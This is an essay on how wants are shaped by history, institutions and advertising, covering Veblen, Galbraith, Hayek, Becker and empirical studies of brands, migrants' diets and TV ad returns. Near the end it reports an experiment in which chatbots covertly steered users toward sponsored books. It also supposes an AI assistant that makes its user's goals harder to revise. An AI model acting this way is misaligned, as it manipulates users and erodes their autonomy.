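Thorstein Veblen's *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899) gave wants for rank their best-known name, *conspicuous consumption*, meaning spending that shows other people how much the spender can afford to waste. One of his examples is a hand-made silver spoon, which costs perhaps a hundred times as much as a machine-made aluminium one and is no better for eating soup. Its owner sincerely finds it beautiful, but if she learns that it is a machine-made copy, she loses most of her pleasure in it, even though it looks the same. If Veblen was right, people can't always tell whether they want something for use or for rank. Witt's theory would predict this, because a person who has often seen costly things admired may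 come to enjoy costliness itself.

A display of wealth works only if it is hard to copy. Suppose that being taken for rich is worth 4 to anyone, and that buying a luxury watch means giving up other things worth 1 to a rich person and 6 to a poorer one. Only the rich buy the watch, so it is a reliable sign of wealth. If incomes grow until the poorer person gives up only 3, both buy it and it no longer distinguishes them. The rich then need a more expensive watch. Witt describes a race like this, in which everyone spends more but standing stays the same on average. As support, he cites the rise in housing's share of American household spending from 23.3 per cent in 1901 to 32.8 per cent in 2002. But people also want space and a short journey to work, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise came from competition for standing.

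In evolutionary accounts of display, a peacock's tail may impress peahens because a weak bird could not survive carrying it. Among human ancestors, people of high standing probably had better access to food, allies and mates, so a taste for standing could have spread. This may explain the general taste, but not why a particular watch brings standing, which depends on local convention.

*Single-Dose Testosterone Administration Increases Men's Preference for Status Goods* (2018), by the neuroscientist Gideon Nave and colleagues, reports one of the stronger tests. The researchers gave 243 men either a placebo or testosterone, a hormone that biologists link to competition for rank in many animals. The men who received testosterone had a stronger preference for high-status brands over brands of similar perceived quality. Because the men were assigned at random, the hormone probably caused the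 difference, but they must have learned which brands are prestigious, since a hormone can't carry that information. The men only stated their preferences, without spending their own money, and a single dose differs from the way testosterone normally works in the body. The result also shows only that biology affects the desire for status goods, not that natural selection favoured people who displayed them.

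Several psychologists had also reported that men want more conspicuous goods after looking at pictures of attractive women. In *Romance, Risk, and Replication* (2015), David Shanks and colleagues tried to reproduce such effects in eight studies with more than 1,600 participants, but none of the studies succeeded.

### People who take their brands with them

Brands help show how wants depend on a person's history. Bronnenberg and Dubé (2016), in *The Formation of Consumer Brand Preferences*, found that the market share of a leading American grocery brand typically varies by 41 percentage points between cities, so a brand with half the market in one city could have 9 per cent in another. Shoppers in the two cities may have different tastes, or the shops may price, stock and promote the brand differently.

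Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow (2010), in *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, separated these explanations by studying people who had moved between US states. About 38,000 households scanned the barcodes of their groceries between 2006 and 2008 and answered a survey about where they were born and when they had moved. For each of 238 kinds of product, from cola to soap, the researchers took the two best-selling brands and calculated how often each household chose the leading one.

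Someone who moves faces the same prices, shelves and advertisements as neighbours who have lived there all their lives. If she still shops differently from them, the difference should come from her past. Let $\mu_0$ be the leading brand's share among people who never left her old state, $\mu_1$ its share among lifelong residents of her new state, and $y$ its share of her own purchases. Then

$$\beta=\frac{y-\mu_0}{\mu_1-\mu_0}$$

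is 0 if she shops like the people she left behind and 1 if she shops like her new neighbours.

On arrival, $\beta$ jumps to about 0.6. Suppose the leading brand has 40 per cent of purchases in the old state and 80 per cent in the new one. A typical mover goes from 40 to 64 per cent almost at once, then takes about 25 years to close half of the remaining gap and reach 72 per cent. Fifty years after a move, the difference between movers and lifelong residents is still statistically significant.

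When people move, the shops around them change at once, but their past experience doesn't. Bronnenberg and colleagues therefore attribute the 60 per cent of the gap between old and new neighbours' purchases that closes immediately to current conditions, and the other 40 per cent to brand preferences. They conclude from this that brand preferences explain 40 per cent of the geographic variation in market shares. These preferences aren't fixed in childhood, since people who moved after the age of 25 also drifted towards their new neighbours' brands.

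The calculation would be wrong if people who move had unusual tastes to begin with. The researchers observed 115 households that moved during the second year of the data. Before moving, these households shopped much like others in their old state, but the sample is small. A better check uses 52 pairs of more recent brands. People who had moved before these brands were on sale bought them in about the same proportions as their new neighbours did. If movers were a different kind of shopper, they should have differed here too.

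It is less clear that the 40 per cent consists of tastes. Bronnenberg and colleagues use "brand preferences" to mean willingness to pay for a brand for any reason, including what people have learned about it, and they acknowledge that their data can't fully separate tastes from information. Skill at appreciating a flavour probably doesn't explain preferences for a cola brand, because shoppers often fail to pick out their favourite in blind tests, and in the "Pepsi Challenge" of the 1970s more than half of the tasters chose Pepsi although Coca-Cola sold more. Lack of information is a more plausible explanation, since someone who is happy with one brand may never try the other, but a can of cola costs so little that people would probably try both within 25 years. An acquired want therefore seems the most likely explanation for cola, though trust in a familiar name may matter more for cold remedies.

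Past experience had a stronger effect on brand preferences for heavily advertised products and for products, such as soda, that people consume around others from a visible package. This fits the idea that wants grow by association and by watching others, although the researchers used their own judgment to decide which products were visible, and other differences between products could explain the pattern. Most studies find that the effect of advertising wears off within months, but brand preferences last for decades because a person who still buys her old brand some of the time renews the association with every purchase.

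### Rice-eaters in wheat country

During the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed between 1.5 and 4 million people, the authorities sent wheat and millet to a population that ate rice. An official inquiry later reported that few people could be persuaded to eat these grains at home, and that wheat was spoiling in storage. This gives some support to Knight's remark about people who starve before they change their diet.

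Atkin (2016), in *The Caloric Costs of Culture*, measured how much food people give up for such tastes. He used Indian surveys from 1983 and 1987–88 that recorded what 240,000 households spent on 169 foods. About 6 per cent of the households included a husband or wife who had moved from another state. He compared these households with neighbours in the same village who faced the same prices and spent the same amount on food.

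Migrants bought more of the foods typical of their home state than their neighbours did, and got 1.6 per cent fewer calories for their money. The loss was largest, at 7.2 per cent, when both husband and wife were migrants and their home foods were expensive in the new village. The typical household in this group had 2,156 calories per person a day and would have had 2,317 with its neighbours' tastes. Badly undernourished households in this group still lost about 5 per cent. But migrants whose home foods were the best value in the new village got about 2 per cent more calories than their neighbours.

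Atkin also tested whether the loss arose because migrants didn't know about the local foods or how to cook them. In India women usually buy and prepare the food, so the loss should then be larger when only the wife is a migrant than when only the husband is. In villages where the migrant's home foods were poor value, the loss was 1.9 per cent when only the wife was a migrant and 3.3 per cent when only the husband was. Atkin attributes this to husbands having more say over what the family eats. The loss was also no smaller among households whose head could read. Migrants partly gave up their home foods where these were especially poor value, which suggests that they knew what the alternatives cost.

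This is better evidence for taste than the brand study, because Atkin could check the rival explanations one by one. But the average loss disappeared among migrants who had arrived at least 20 years earlier, and it was only 1.7 per cent for those in this group whose home foods were poor value. These migrants may have come to like the local food or learned to cook it better. A follower of Stigler and Becker could add that a childhood of eating rice makes people better at enjoying rice, and Atkin's tests don't rule this out.

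The division of Germany allowed economists to ask a similar question about politics. In *Good-bye Lenin (or Not?)* (2007), Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln compared survey answers from eastern and western Germans in 1997 and 2002. Easterners were more likely to want the state to provide for people who were old, sick or unemployed, even after allowing for differences in economic circumstances. The difference was greatest among older people, who had lived longest under communism. It was shrinking at a rate that would close it in one or two generations.

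The border between East and West Germany followed the lines between occupying armies, so the inhabitants had not chosen their system. But many people left the East before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who stayed may have been more comfortable with a large state. Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann pointed out in 2020 that the two regions also differed before the war, for example in the size of the working class.

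Attitudes to the state also depend on both what people want and what they believe. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln found that East Germans were more likely than West Germans to think that social conditions, more than effort or ability, determine how people's lives turn out. Someone who believes this has a reason to want more help for the unemployed, even if she cares about them no more than a West German does. Communism probably changed people's political attitudes, but it may have done so partly by changing their beliefs about how society works.

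### How markets and institutions shape preferences

The American economist Samuel Bowles had already argued in *Endogenous Preferences* (1998) that every way of organising an economy influences what people want. In his view, markets, firms and governments determine whom people deal with, what tasks they do and what they get for it, and people learn from all of this. He uses "preferences" to include values and habits as well as tastes for goods.

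Bowles counts a preference as changed only if people still act on it in situations where the original rule no longer applies. If a restaurant pays its waiters to smile, they will smile more at work, but by this test their preferences haven't changed if they don't also smile more elsewhere.

Some of Bowles's own evidence doesn't meet this standard. In experiments by Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues, one person proposed how to share $10 with another. Proposers offered less when the experimenters described the task as an exchange and gave the proposer's role to whoever did better in a quiz. Bowles concludes that market-like situations bring out self-interest that people already have, without making them more selfish.

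William Upton offered money to some of 1,261 prospective blood donors in Kansas City and Denver. Among people with a strong record of giving, those offered money were substantially less likely to donate than those who were not. The offer may have reduced their desire to help. They may also have worried that a paid donation would look less generous, which would mean that payment changed what giving meant rather than how much they cared.

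Markets can also affect which traits are worth having. In Thailand, buyers of wholesale rice can check its quality on the spot, so they can trade with strangers. Buyers of raw rubber can't, so they rely on sellers they know. A reputation for honesty is therefore more valuable in the rubber trade, and Bowles expects honesty to spread more easily where it is rewarded.

Traits also spread for reasons other than their benefits. Children learn from parents, teachers and friends, and people often copy whatever is common. Bowles notes that ethnic groups keep distinct food tastes for a long time, although children's tastes resemble their own parents' surprisingly little. He compares this with accents, which people pick up mostly from friends and rivals.

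His model of *cultural transmission* combines copying with payoffs. Let $p$ be the share of people with trait $x$, while everyone else has trait $y$. Let $b_x$ and $b_y$ be the payoffs to the two traits, and $\alpha$ the weight people put on copying. In a simple version in which people favour whichever trait more than half of them have, $x$ spreads if

$$\alpha\left(p-\tfrac12\right)>(1-\alpha)(b_y-b_x).$$

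Suppose people give equal weight to copying and payoffs, and that $y$ pays 0.2 more than $x$. Then $x$ spreads if more than 70 per cent of people have it and dies out if fewer do. A custom that leaves people worse off can therefore survive because it is already common. Schooling or migration that cuts its share from 75 to 65 per cent could end it, even if the payoffs stay the same.

Bowles admits that little of the evidence would convince a determined sceptic, and that researchers didn't know how long a trait lasts once the institution behind it has gone. The later German evidence helps with the second point, since attitudes still differed more than a decade after the communist state had disappeared. In *Endogenous Social Preferences*, Carpenter (2005) tested Bowles's kind of claim about markets in an experiment. People showed less concern for others in more anonymous settings. Competition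 reduced this concern further, partly by encouraging opportunism and partly through the effect of the market itself on participants. But an experiment is short compared with a working life, so it can't show whether such changes last.

In 1998, Bowles's best evidence for lasting effects came from studies of jobs. The sociologist Melvin Kohn and his collaborators studied working men in the United States, Japan and Poland over three decades. Men who made their own decisions at work also valued independence more in their leisure and in their children. Using data that followed people over time, Kohn's team found that jobs changed people, though independent people may also choose jobs that allow independence.

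Skill could explain some of this. A clerk who becomes a manager gets practice at making decisions, and may enjoy independence more because he is better at using it. But that doesn't explain why he would want it for his children, who have had no such practice. He may have come to value independence for its own sake, or he may have learned at work that independent people do better and want his children to have the same advantage.

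## Galbraith's argument that production creates wants, and Hayek's reply

Sellers often try to change what their customers want. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith (1958) argued in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, that this weakens the usual case for producing more. Economists value output because it satisfies wants, and Galbraith thought this a poor reason if production also creates those wants.

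### Galbraith's premises

Galbraith's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In a rich society, most people have already met their most pressing needs, such as food and shelter.
2. Many of their remaining wants come from the production of goods. Some arise when people see what others have, and producers create others through advertising and salesmanship.
3. If production creates a want, that want cannot show that the production is urgent.
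4. So people in a rich society may be no better off with more private output than with less.

He called the dependence of wants on the process that satisfies them the *dependence effect*.

Galbraith thought it obvious that wants become less pressing as people grow richer, but he could not prove it. An economist can always reply that nobody knows whether hunger hurts a poor man more than envy of a neighbour's new car will hurt him once he is rich. Galbraith therefore turned to the origin of wants, hoping to avoid that comparison by arguing that production had caused the envy.

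Galbraith's evidence for the dependence effect was partly emulation, in which "one man's consumption becomes his neighbor's wish", and partly advertising. He put American spending on advertising at about $10 billion in 1956 and said it had been growing by more than $1 billion a year. He also argued that a hungry man never needs to be told that he needs food, so a want that advertising can create must not be very urgent. This last step is weak, because people with high blood pressure usually feel nothing and need a doctor to tell them they have it, yet treatment may save their lives.

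To explain why the origin of a want matters, Galbraith imagined a man whom demons attack every morning, making him crave silk shirts one day and kitchenware, chamber pots or orange squash the next. If the demons come from outside, it makes sense to find him the goods. But if he bred the demons himself, and trying to calm them stirs them up further, he might ask whether he needs "more goods or fewer demons". Galbraith also compared economists who praise production to someone who raises money for hospital beds without noticing that the town doctor is filling them by running people over.

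As Econlib points out, Galbraith thought a society could have good reason to satisfy even frivolous, bizarre or immoral wants, as long as the process of satisfying them had not created them.

A little arithmetic shows how strong the dependence effect would have to be. Suppose that people's dissatisfaction is the gap between what they want, $W$, and what they consume, $C$, and that each extra unit of consumption adds $k$ units to what they want. If consumption rises by 10, the gap changes by

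$$\Delta(W-C)=10k-10.$$

If $k$ is 0.4, the gap shrinks by 6, so growth still does more than half the good it seems to do. If $k$ is 1, the gap stays the same, and people are like Galbraith's squirrel, which runs to keep up with a wheel it turns itself. If $k$ is 1.5, the gap grows by 5. Galbraith wrote only that welfare "may be the same" at a higher level of production. Neither he nor the economists who took $k$ to be zero had measured anything like it.

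Galbraith concluded that the United States had plenty of private goods but poor public services, and should shift resources towards the latter. Later in the book he argued that almost all advertising promotes private goods, which tilts people's wants towards them. But the dependence effect is not enough to support shifting resources to public services. Even if a bigger car adds nothing to its owner's welfare, a wider road may add nothing either, because drivers may soon come to expect even wider roads.

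### Hayek's answer

Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, accepted much of what Galbraith said about where wants come from and denied that his conclusion followed. His reply can also be set out in steps:

1. Apart from a few inborn wants, people learn what to want from the society around them.
2. A learned want can be as important as any other.
3. Many influences shape what people want, so no single producer can determine it.
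4. So a want may be important even if people would not have it unless someone produced the thing they want.

Hayek's main example was literature. Nobody wanted novels before somebody wrote them, and Hayek admitted that his own taste for Jane Austen and Anthony Trollope was not "original with myself". Schools deliberately give children such tastes, sometimes with the help of working writers. If the wants that production creates had little value, literature would have little value too.

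Novels are a good counterexample because they meet Galbraith's condition exactly, since writing and publishing them both creates the taste for them and satisfies it. They also show a flaw in measuring welfare by the gap between wants and consumption. A pupil who has never heard of Trollope wants none of his novels and has none, so the gap is zero. If a teacher persuades her to want ten of them and she reads all ten, the gap is zero again. By that measure the teacher has done nothing for her, although she may be very glad to have read them. Galbraith wrote that production "only fills a void that it has itself created", but the pupil had no void before the class, and reading the novels has given her something she didn't have then.

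Galbraith can still defend a narrower version of his third premise. If people want something after a firm has started to produce and promote it, that doesn't show the firm was right to produce it. Producing it needs some other justification. One is easy to find for novels, since people who have read them often think their lives are better for it, but harder to find for the tail fins on American cars of the 1950s.

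Hayek also discussed people who spend money only to keep up with their neighbours. He recalled Europeans who went short of food to dress respectably. They may have spent unwisely, he wrote, but they clearly still had important needs, which counts against Galbraith's premise that rich societies have met such needs. But spending more on clothes would not necessarily help, because people can't all gain in rank. *Keeping up with "The Joneses"* (2022) gives a mathematical model in which comparisons with other people can make welfare fall as consumption rises. Under some conditions in the model, a tax on consumption makes people better off even if the government wastes all the revenue.

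### How much power do sellers need?

Hayek allowed that Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want. Part of their dispute is therefore factual. Hayek thought a producer plainly could not do this, because every producer competes with others for the same buyers, and because the example of friends and neighbours influences people much more than any one seller does.

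The decline of General Motors supports Hayek, since a firm that could determine what people want would have kept its market share. In *The New Industrial State* (1967), Galbraith wrote that the company made about half of American cars, so its designs were the fashion. Econlib reports that by 2005 its market share had fallen by more than half.

But most of the buyers General Motors lost went to other carmakers rather than to the bus. Galbraith's 1958 argument was about production as a whole, so it depends only on the combined effect of all sellers. Suppose two soft drink makers each run a campaign. Each wins five customers from the other and persuades two people to buy a soft drink instead of drinking water. The ten switches between brands cancel out, and neither firm has determined what anyone wants, but four more people now buy soft drinks. Hayek recognised that producers' uncoordinated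 efforts together form part of the environment that shapes people's wants, but he didn't say how large a part.

Hayek may also have conceded too much. If a teacher could make every pupil love poetry for life, that love would be no less valuable because the teacher was certain to succeed. Knowing how much power sellers have helps us estimate how many wants they create, but not whether people are better off for having those wants.

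Munier and Wang (2006), in *Consumer Sovereign and Consumption Routine*, take a position between Galbraith's and Hayek's, arguing that producers and consumers share power because both have limited knowledge. That seems right, though power can be shared very unequally.

Chirat (2022), in *Consumer sovereignty in the digital society*, argues that technology has strengthened Galbraith's case. Online advertisers can use records of people's past behaviour to choose whom to address, and Chirat thinks this makes the dependence effect stronger than it was in the television era. In his account, digital platforms have also taken over much of the influence over how resources are used that Galbraith attributed to large industrial firms.

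Mobile Dev Memo's *The Prosperous Society*, a podcast series from July 2026, uses the same technology to argue against Galbraith. It grants that repetition could shape wants when the whole country saw the same detergent commercial. But online, hundreds of millions of products are for sale, far too many for anyone to browse, and advertising mostly shows people things they are already inclined to want. For example, someone who plays strategy games and often buys extras in them will see an advertisement for another strategy game.

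This is a plausible account of how a lot of targeted advertising works, but it doesn't show whether the players benefit. A record of heavy spending looks the same whether a player loves the games or can't stop playing them. The series also explains that a campaign's profit may depend on a few people who spend far more than the rest, which gives advertisers a reason to seek out both kinds of player.

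Software that chooses which products to show people poses a more direct problem for Hayek, who relied on consumers having a choice between competing offers. The Irish Examiner's *AI doesn’t force us to buy stuff we don't need* reports a 2026 experiment with 2,012 people in which chatbots steered users towards sponsored books far more often than conventional search rankings did. Most participants did not recognise the promotion. They may all have wanted a book beforehand, though, so the result is better evidence that a seller can redirect a want than that it can create one.

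### Two defences of Galbraith

In *The Dependence Effect, Consumption and Happiness*, Dutt (2008) defends Galbraith against three criticisms: that firms cannot create wants without consumers' consent, that people may gain from consuming more even if firms created their wants, and that higher consumption helps people by raising total demand.

Dutt draws on research into income and happiness to counter the claim that people gain anyway. Galbraith would expect the Easterlin paradox, but economists dispute it, and adaptive utility could produce it even in a country with no advertising. The happiness research is therefore better evidence that growth may disappoint people than that sellers are to blame.

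Dutt answers the point about total demand with a model of economic growth. In the model, if advertising leads workers to borrow to buy more, demand rises at first. Later the workers pay interest to richer people, who save more of what they receive, and demand falls. The benefit to the economy might therefore not last, although this result depends on people paying for their new wants with debt.

Douglas (2016), in *Contrived desires, affluence, and welfare*, applies the dependence effect to a different problem, the case for redistributing income. The British economist A. C. Pigou had favoured moving income from rich to poor because an extra pound does more for a poor person. Critics replied that nobody can prove this, because nobody can compare one person's satisfaction with another's. Douglas argues that Galbraith offers a way round the problem. Roughly, if a rich man wants a second yacht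 only because somebody contrived the want, he need not lose anything when both the want and the yacht disappear, while the poor gain from the money, so there is no loss to weigh against their gain. But a real tax would take the money and leave the want, and it would probably also cut into things the rich man wanted all along.

### Rothbard's demand for a standard

The free-market economist Murray Rothbard rejected the idea that wants can be created in *Professor Galbraith and the Sin of Affluence*, which the Mises Institute publishes. He argued that advertisers can persuade people but can't create their wants, since each person has to choose which ideas to act on. He asked how Galbraith could have resisted advertising and written a book against it if advertising determined what people want. But advertising can have a strong influence without working on everybody, and people often adopt an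 idea because somebody has kept repeating it to them.

Rothbard also thought that creating wants would be bad business. If people already dislike scrubbing, a firm can sell them a cleanser that needs no rubbing much more cheaply than it can persuade them that cleansers ought to be blue. If serving existing wants weren't cheaper, he said, firms would have no reason to spend so much to find out what consumers want. This probably explains much of ordinary commerce. But it doesn't rule out firms creating wants where existing ones are well served, and a firm can also use market research to find out what people are anxious about.

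Rothbard argues that consumers can easily test advertisers' claims. If a cleanser is advertised as needing no rubbing and buyers still have to rub, they won't buy it again. This test would work badly for a bad-breath cure sold to someone who never had bad breath, because when nobody recoils from her, she may well conclude that the cure is working.

Rothbard also pointed out that people keep working for their last $1,000 of income, which shows that they value what it buys more than the leisure they give up. That is true given their present wants, but it doesn't answer Galbraith, who objected to how they came to have those wants. Galbraith also expected people to keep working, since he compared them to a squirrel running to keep up with a wheel that it turns itself.

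Two of Rothbard's objections are more serious. He complained that Galbraith treated firms and governments differently. Government departments also pay for publicity, often to win support for their own budgets, and Galbraith wanted more public education partly because it would change people's tastes. If a want is suspect because its supplier created it, wants for public services can be suspect too. Galbraith also admitted that no test could show when a country had struck the right balance between private and public spending.

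Rothbard's other serious objection was that Galbraith gave no standard for telling created wants from legitimate ones. Hayek's example of literature makes this objection harder to answer, because both the novelist and the maker of a useless cure create the wants they satisfy. Galbraith needs to explain why creating a want is wrong in the second case but not in the first.

### Four created wants

One possible standard is whether a product enriches its buyer's life or only relieves a discomfort that its seller caused. Suppose a woman has never thought about her elbows. She then reads in an advertisement that people notice dull elbows, and her embarrassment is as bad for her as losing 10. She pays 4 for a cream that removes the embarrassment, so her consumer surplus is $10-4=6$. But without the advertisement, she would not have been embarrassed and would have kept her 4.

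Now suppose a literature class teaches her to enjoy novels, and she would pay up to 10 for one that costs 4. Her surplus is again 6, but this time she is better off by 6 than before the class, because she would have been no worse off than before if the bookshop had sold out.

In both cases, her overall gain from acquiring the want and buying the product is

$$G=(v-p)-d,$$

where $v$ is the most she would pay, $p$ is the price and $d$ is the harm that the new want does her while it goes unmet. For the novel, $d$ is zero and $G$ is 6. For the cream, $d$ is 10 and $G$ is $-4$. Galbraith's void is the case in which $d$ equals $v$, so that even a free product would only take the buyer back to where she started. Hayek chose an example in which $d$ is close to zero. The example treats her welfare before and after her tastes change as if both were on one scale, which is a large assumption, but the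 contrast between the two purchases is clear enough without exact numbers.

A new device can move from one side to the other. Few people had asked for a smartphone before they saw one, and most early buyers had been happy without one, so $d$ was small. Now that banks, employers and schools expect everyone to have one, going without is a real hardship. Most of this hardship arose because other people adopted the phone, not because its makers advertised it. The hardship makes the phone's current value to its owners a poor measure of how much they have gained from its invention.

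With cigarettes, the harm comes from use. The first few may be pleasant, or at least a way to join in, but a regular smoker smokes partly to stop a craving caused by earlier cigarettes. As the craving grows, both $v$ and $d$ rise. The smoker's surplus on each pack can therefore increase while smoking does him less and less good, even ignoring the damage to his lungs.

Relief is not a perfect guide, though. Many coffee drinkers get a headache if they miss their morning cup, so coffee partly relieves a discomfort that it caused. Most of them would say they are happy with this, while many smokers wish they had never started. This suggests another standard, *reflective endorsement*: whether a person who understood how she acquired a want, and what it does to her, would be glad to have it. The reader would probably be glad of her taste for novels, and most phone owners would keep their phones.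 The woman with the cream would probably not be glad of her embarrassment, especially once she learned that nobody had been looking at her elbows.

She might still endorse buying the cream, because if the advertisements have made people look at elbows, using it may be quite sensible. But she would reject the want itself, so the question has to be about the want, not the purchase.

A harder problem is that whatever creates a want may also change the person who judges that want. Someone who has studied literature judges her education by standards she learned from it. A seller might hope to change customers in the same way, so that they approve of being customers. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) adds a useful condition, that people should be able to revise what they have endorsed. A reader who tires of Trollope can stop reading him, but a smoker who changes his mind about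 smoking may need several attempts to quit. The condition would also count against an AI assistant that pursued its user's stated goals but gradually made them harder for the user to change.

Profit does not make a created want bad. Bookshops profit from novels just as other sellers profit from the cream and the cigarettes, and a preacher who makes a congregation ashamed of their bodies may do them a great deal of harm without earning anything from it. But profit is a reason to look more closely. The maker of the cream earns money only while women worry about their elbows, whereas the teacher gets the same salary whether or not the pupils ever buy another novel.

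## What advertising does to consumers

The maker of an elbow cream advertises because it expects to sell more cream. But if buyers have fixed tastes and already know every product and price, an advertisement gives them no reason to buy anything different. To increase sales, it must change what people want, what they know or what they get from the product. Bagwell (2003), in *The Economic Analysis of Advertising*, calls these explanations the persuasive, informative and complementary views.

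### One advertisement, three explanations

Suppose a television advertisement shows a woman in a yellow raincoat laughing with friends in a downpour. The only information it gives is the brand name. A viewer sees it several times and buys the coat.

If a woman buys a yellow coat after seeing it advertised, the advertisement may have been *persuasive* and changed her tastes. In that case, she used to be indifferent between the yellow coat and a plain one and now prefers the yellow one, although she has learned nothing about either. The advertisement may instead have been *informative* and left her tastes unchanged. She may not have known that the coat existed, or she may suspect that no firm would spend so much to promote a coat that leaks. Finally, the advertisement may have been *complementary*. She has always wanted to look adventurous, and wearing the coat now makes her look that way because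 other people have seen the advertisement too.

All three explanations allow sales to rise, but they differ on prices. Persuaded buyers are loyal to a brand, so fewer of them leave when its price goes up. Informed buyers know of more alternatives, so more of them leave. A firm that can choose its own price earns most by charging

$$p=\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon-1}\,c,$$

where $c$ is the cost of making one more unit and $\varepsilon$, which must be above 1, is the elasticity of demand for its product. If a coat costs 60 to make and the elasticity is 3, the best price is 90. If persuasion lowers the elasticity to 2, the price rises to 120. If information raises it to 4, the price falls to 80.

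Actual prices also depend on the cost of advertising and on whether higher sales make production cheaper, so even persuasive advertising might lower prices. Under the complementary view, advertising could raise or lower prices, depending on how the advertisement changes the coat's value to the buyer.

Economists have looked for these effects in whole industries, with mixed results. Bagwell describes work by Lester Telser, who found in 1964 that market shares in food, soap and cosmetics were less stable where firms advertised more. If advertising mainly tied buyers to brands, we would expect those shares to be more stable. William Comanor and Thomas Wilson found that industries that advertised more also earned higher profits, and concluded that advertising kept new competitors out. But a firm that makes a large profit on each sale has more reason to advertise, so the high profits could have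 led to the advertising. Bagwell concludes that no single view of advertising is right for every market.

### What buyers can learn from an empty advertisement

In the 1970s the economist Phillip Nelson argued that buyers can learn something from the mere fact that a firm advertises, even if the advertisement, like the one for the raincoat, contains no facts about the product. He was thinking mainly of *experience goods*, whose quality people can judge only by using them.

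Suppose a coffee firm spends 8 on advertising for each new customer and makes a profit of 3 on each jar, before advertising. If the coffee is good, the customer buys four jars, and the firm makes 4 after advertising. If it is bad, she buys one jar, and the firm loses 5. Only the good coffee is worth advertising, so shoppers who choose advertised coffee will do well. Bagwell notes that Nelson's argument holds even if people respond to advertising without thinking.

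Richard Schmalensee pointed out a weakness in this argument. Bad coffee may be cheaper to make, and if the firm earns 9 on the first jar, advertising pays even though nobody buys a second. Nelson did find that firms advertise experience goods more heavily than goods that people can judge before they buy, but he admitted that his classification of goods was somewhat arbitrary.

Stigler and Becker thought that the content of an advertisement could not show whether it was persuasive or informative. For example, an offer to sell a genuine dollar bill for 10 cents states only facts, but few advertisements would be more persuasive.

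### Two models with fixed tastes

Stigler and Becker's own model of advertising belongs to the complementary view. A household combines a product with its advertising to make a commodity such as prestige:

$$Z=g(A)\,X,\qquad \pi_Z=\frac{p_X}{g(A)}.$$

Here $X$ is the number of coats, $A$ is the amount of advertising and $g(A)$ is the prestige that each coat brings, which rises with advertising. The household values prestige, $Z$, whose shadow price is $\pi_Z$. If a coat costs 100 and brings 1 unit of prestige, $\pi_Z$ is 100. If advertising raises the prestige of each coat to 1.25 units, $\pi_Z$ falls to 80. The household buys more prestige because prestige has become cheaper, while the household's tastes stay the same. Stigler and Becker allow the household to be wrong about what it is getting.

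Advertising that raises the prestige each coat provides need not lead people to buy more coats, just as greater skill at listening to music need not lead them to listen for longer. If demand for prestige has a constant elasticity $\eta$, the number of coats that people buy at a given price is proportional to $g^{\eta-1}$. With an elasticity of 1.5, they buy 12 per cent more coats after the advertising. With an elasticity of 0.5, they buy 11 per cent fewer, because each coat now provides more prestige. Advertising is therefore most profitable when demand for prestige is elastic, for example because jewellery, cars and parties also provide it. So Stigler and Becker expect that competition can encourage firms to advertise, whereas on the persuasive view firms advertise partly to escape competition.

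Becker and Murphy (1993), in *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad*, put the advertisement itself into the utility function:

$$U=U(A,X,Y),\qquad \frac{\partial^2U}{\partial A\,\partial X}>0,$$

where $Y$ is everything else. The second expression means that a unit of the product is worth more to someone who has seen more of its advertising, much as popcorn is better at the cinema. The advertisement itself can be pleasant or unpleasant. If an advertisement makes a woman ashamed of her elbows, it lowers her utility but raises the value of the cream to her, and her utility function is the same throughout. Becker thinks many television advertisements make viewers anxious, envious or guilty in this way, and that broadcasters offer entertaining programmes to make up for it.

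A researcher who sees only purchases can't tell this effect of advertising apart from a change of taste, as with skill at music. Becker replies that horror films and expensive cars also affect what people feel and buy, but economists don't usually say that these goods change tastes.

The complementary view also predicts that if advertising makes a product more enjoyable, owning the product should make its advertising more enjoyable. Becker cites psychologists who found that people paid more attention to advertisements for a car after they had bought one. *An Empirical Analysis of Complementarities Between the Consumption of Goods and Advertisements* tests the prediction with records of what households bought and which television advertisements they watched. Households skipped fewer advertisements for brands they had bought more of. This supports Becker and Murphy, though some buyers may watch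 mainly to reassure themselves that they chose well.

### The returns to advertising 288 brands

All these explanations assume that advertising works. In *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021) measured how well it works for 288 leading American brands of packaged goods. They combined weekly sales in 12,671 stores from 2010 to 2014 with records of the television advertising people saw in each area.

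Advertising's effect is hard to measure mainly because firms advertise most where and when people are already inclined to buy. A firm that advertises ice cream in July will sell a lot of it, but it would have sold a lot anyway. Shapiro and colleagues therefore compared each store with itself over time, adjusting for the season and for national changes from month to month. Much of the remaining variation in advertising comes from accidents in how firms buy airtime. They buy most of it far in advance, often in bulk, and later pick up unsold slots where they happen to be cheap.

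As a check, the researchers looked only at stores in counties along the borders between television markets. Firms can't buy local airtime for part of a market, so people who live a few miles apart can see different amounts of advertising for the same brand. The results were almost identical.

The researchers report an *advertising elasticity* for each brand, which is the percentage by which sales rise, now and over the following year, when advertising rises by 1 per cent. The median was 0.014. A brand with this elasticity that sells 100,000 packs a week would sell about 1,000 more a week if it permanently doubled its advertising. With the median response to price, a price cut of 0.6 per cent would raise its sales by the same amount.

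Elasticities varied a good deal between brands, with the middle half between −0.008 and 0.043 and a tenth above 0.09. About two thirds of the estimates were too close to zero, given their margins of error, to show any effect. Another 26 per cent were clearly positive and 7 per cent clearly negative. Chance alone would make only 2 or 3 per cent clearly negative, and it seems unlikely that so many firms drive customers away by advertising, so the method may not have removed every source of bias.

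These small effects make most advertising unprofitable at the margin. Suppose a brand has sales of $1 million a week and spends the median share, 2.8 per cent or $28,000, on television advertising. If it cancels one week's advertising, an elasticity of 0.014 implies that it will lose about $14,000 of sales over the following year. At a profit margin of 30 per cent, the brand gives up about $4,000 in profit to save $28,000. Shapiro and colleagues found that a typical week's advertising lost money for more than 80 per cent of brands.

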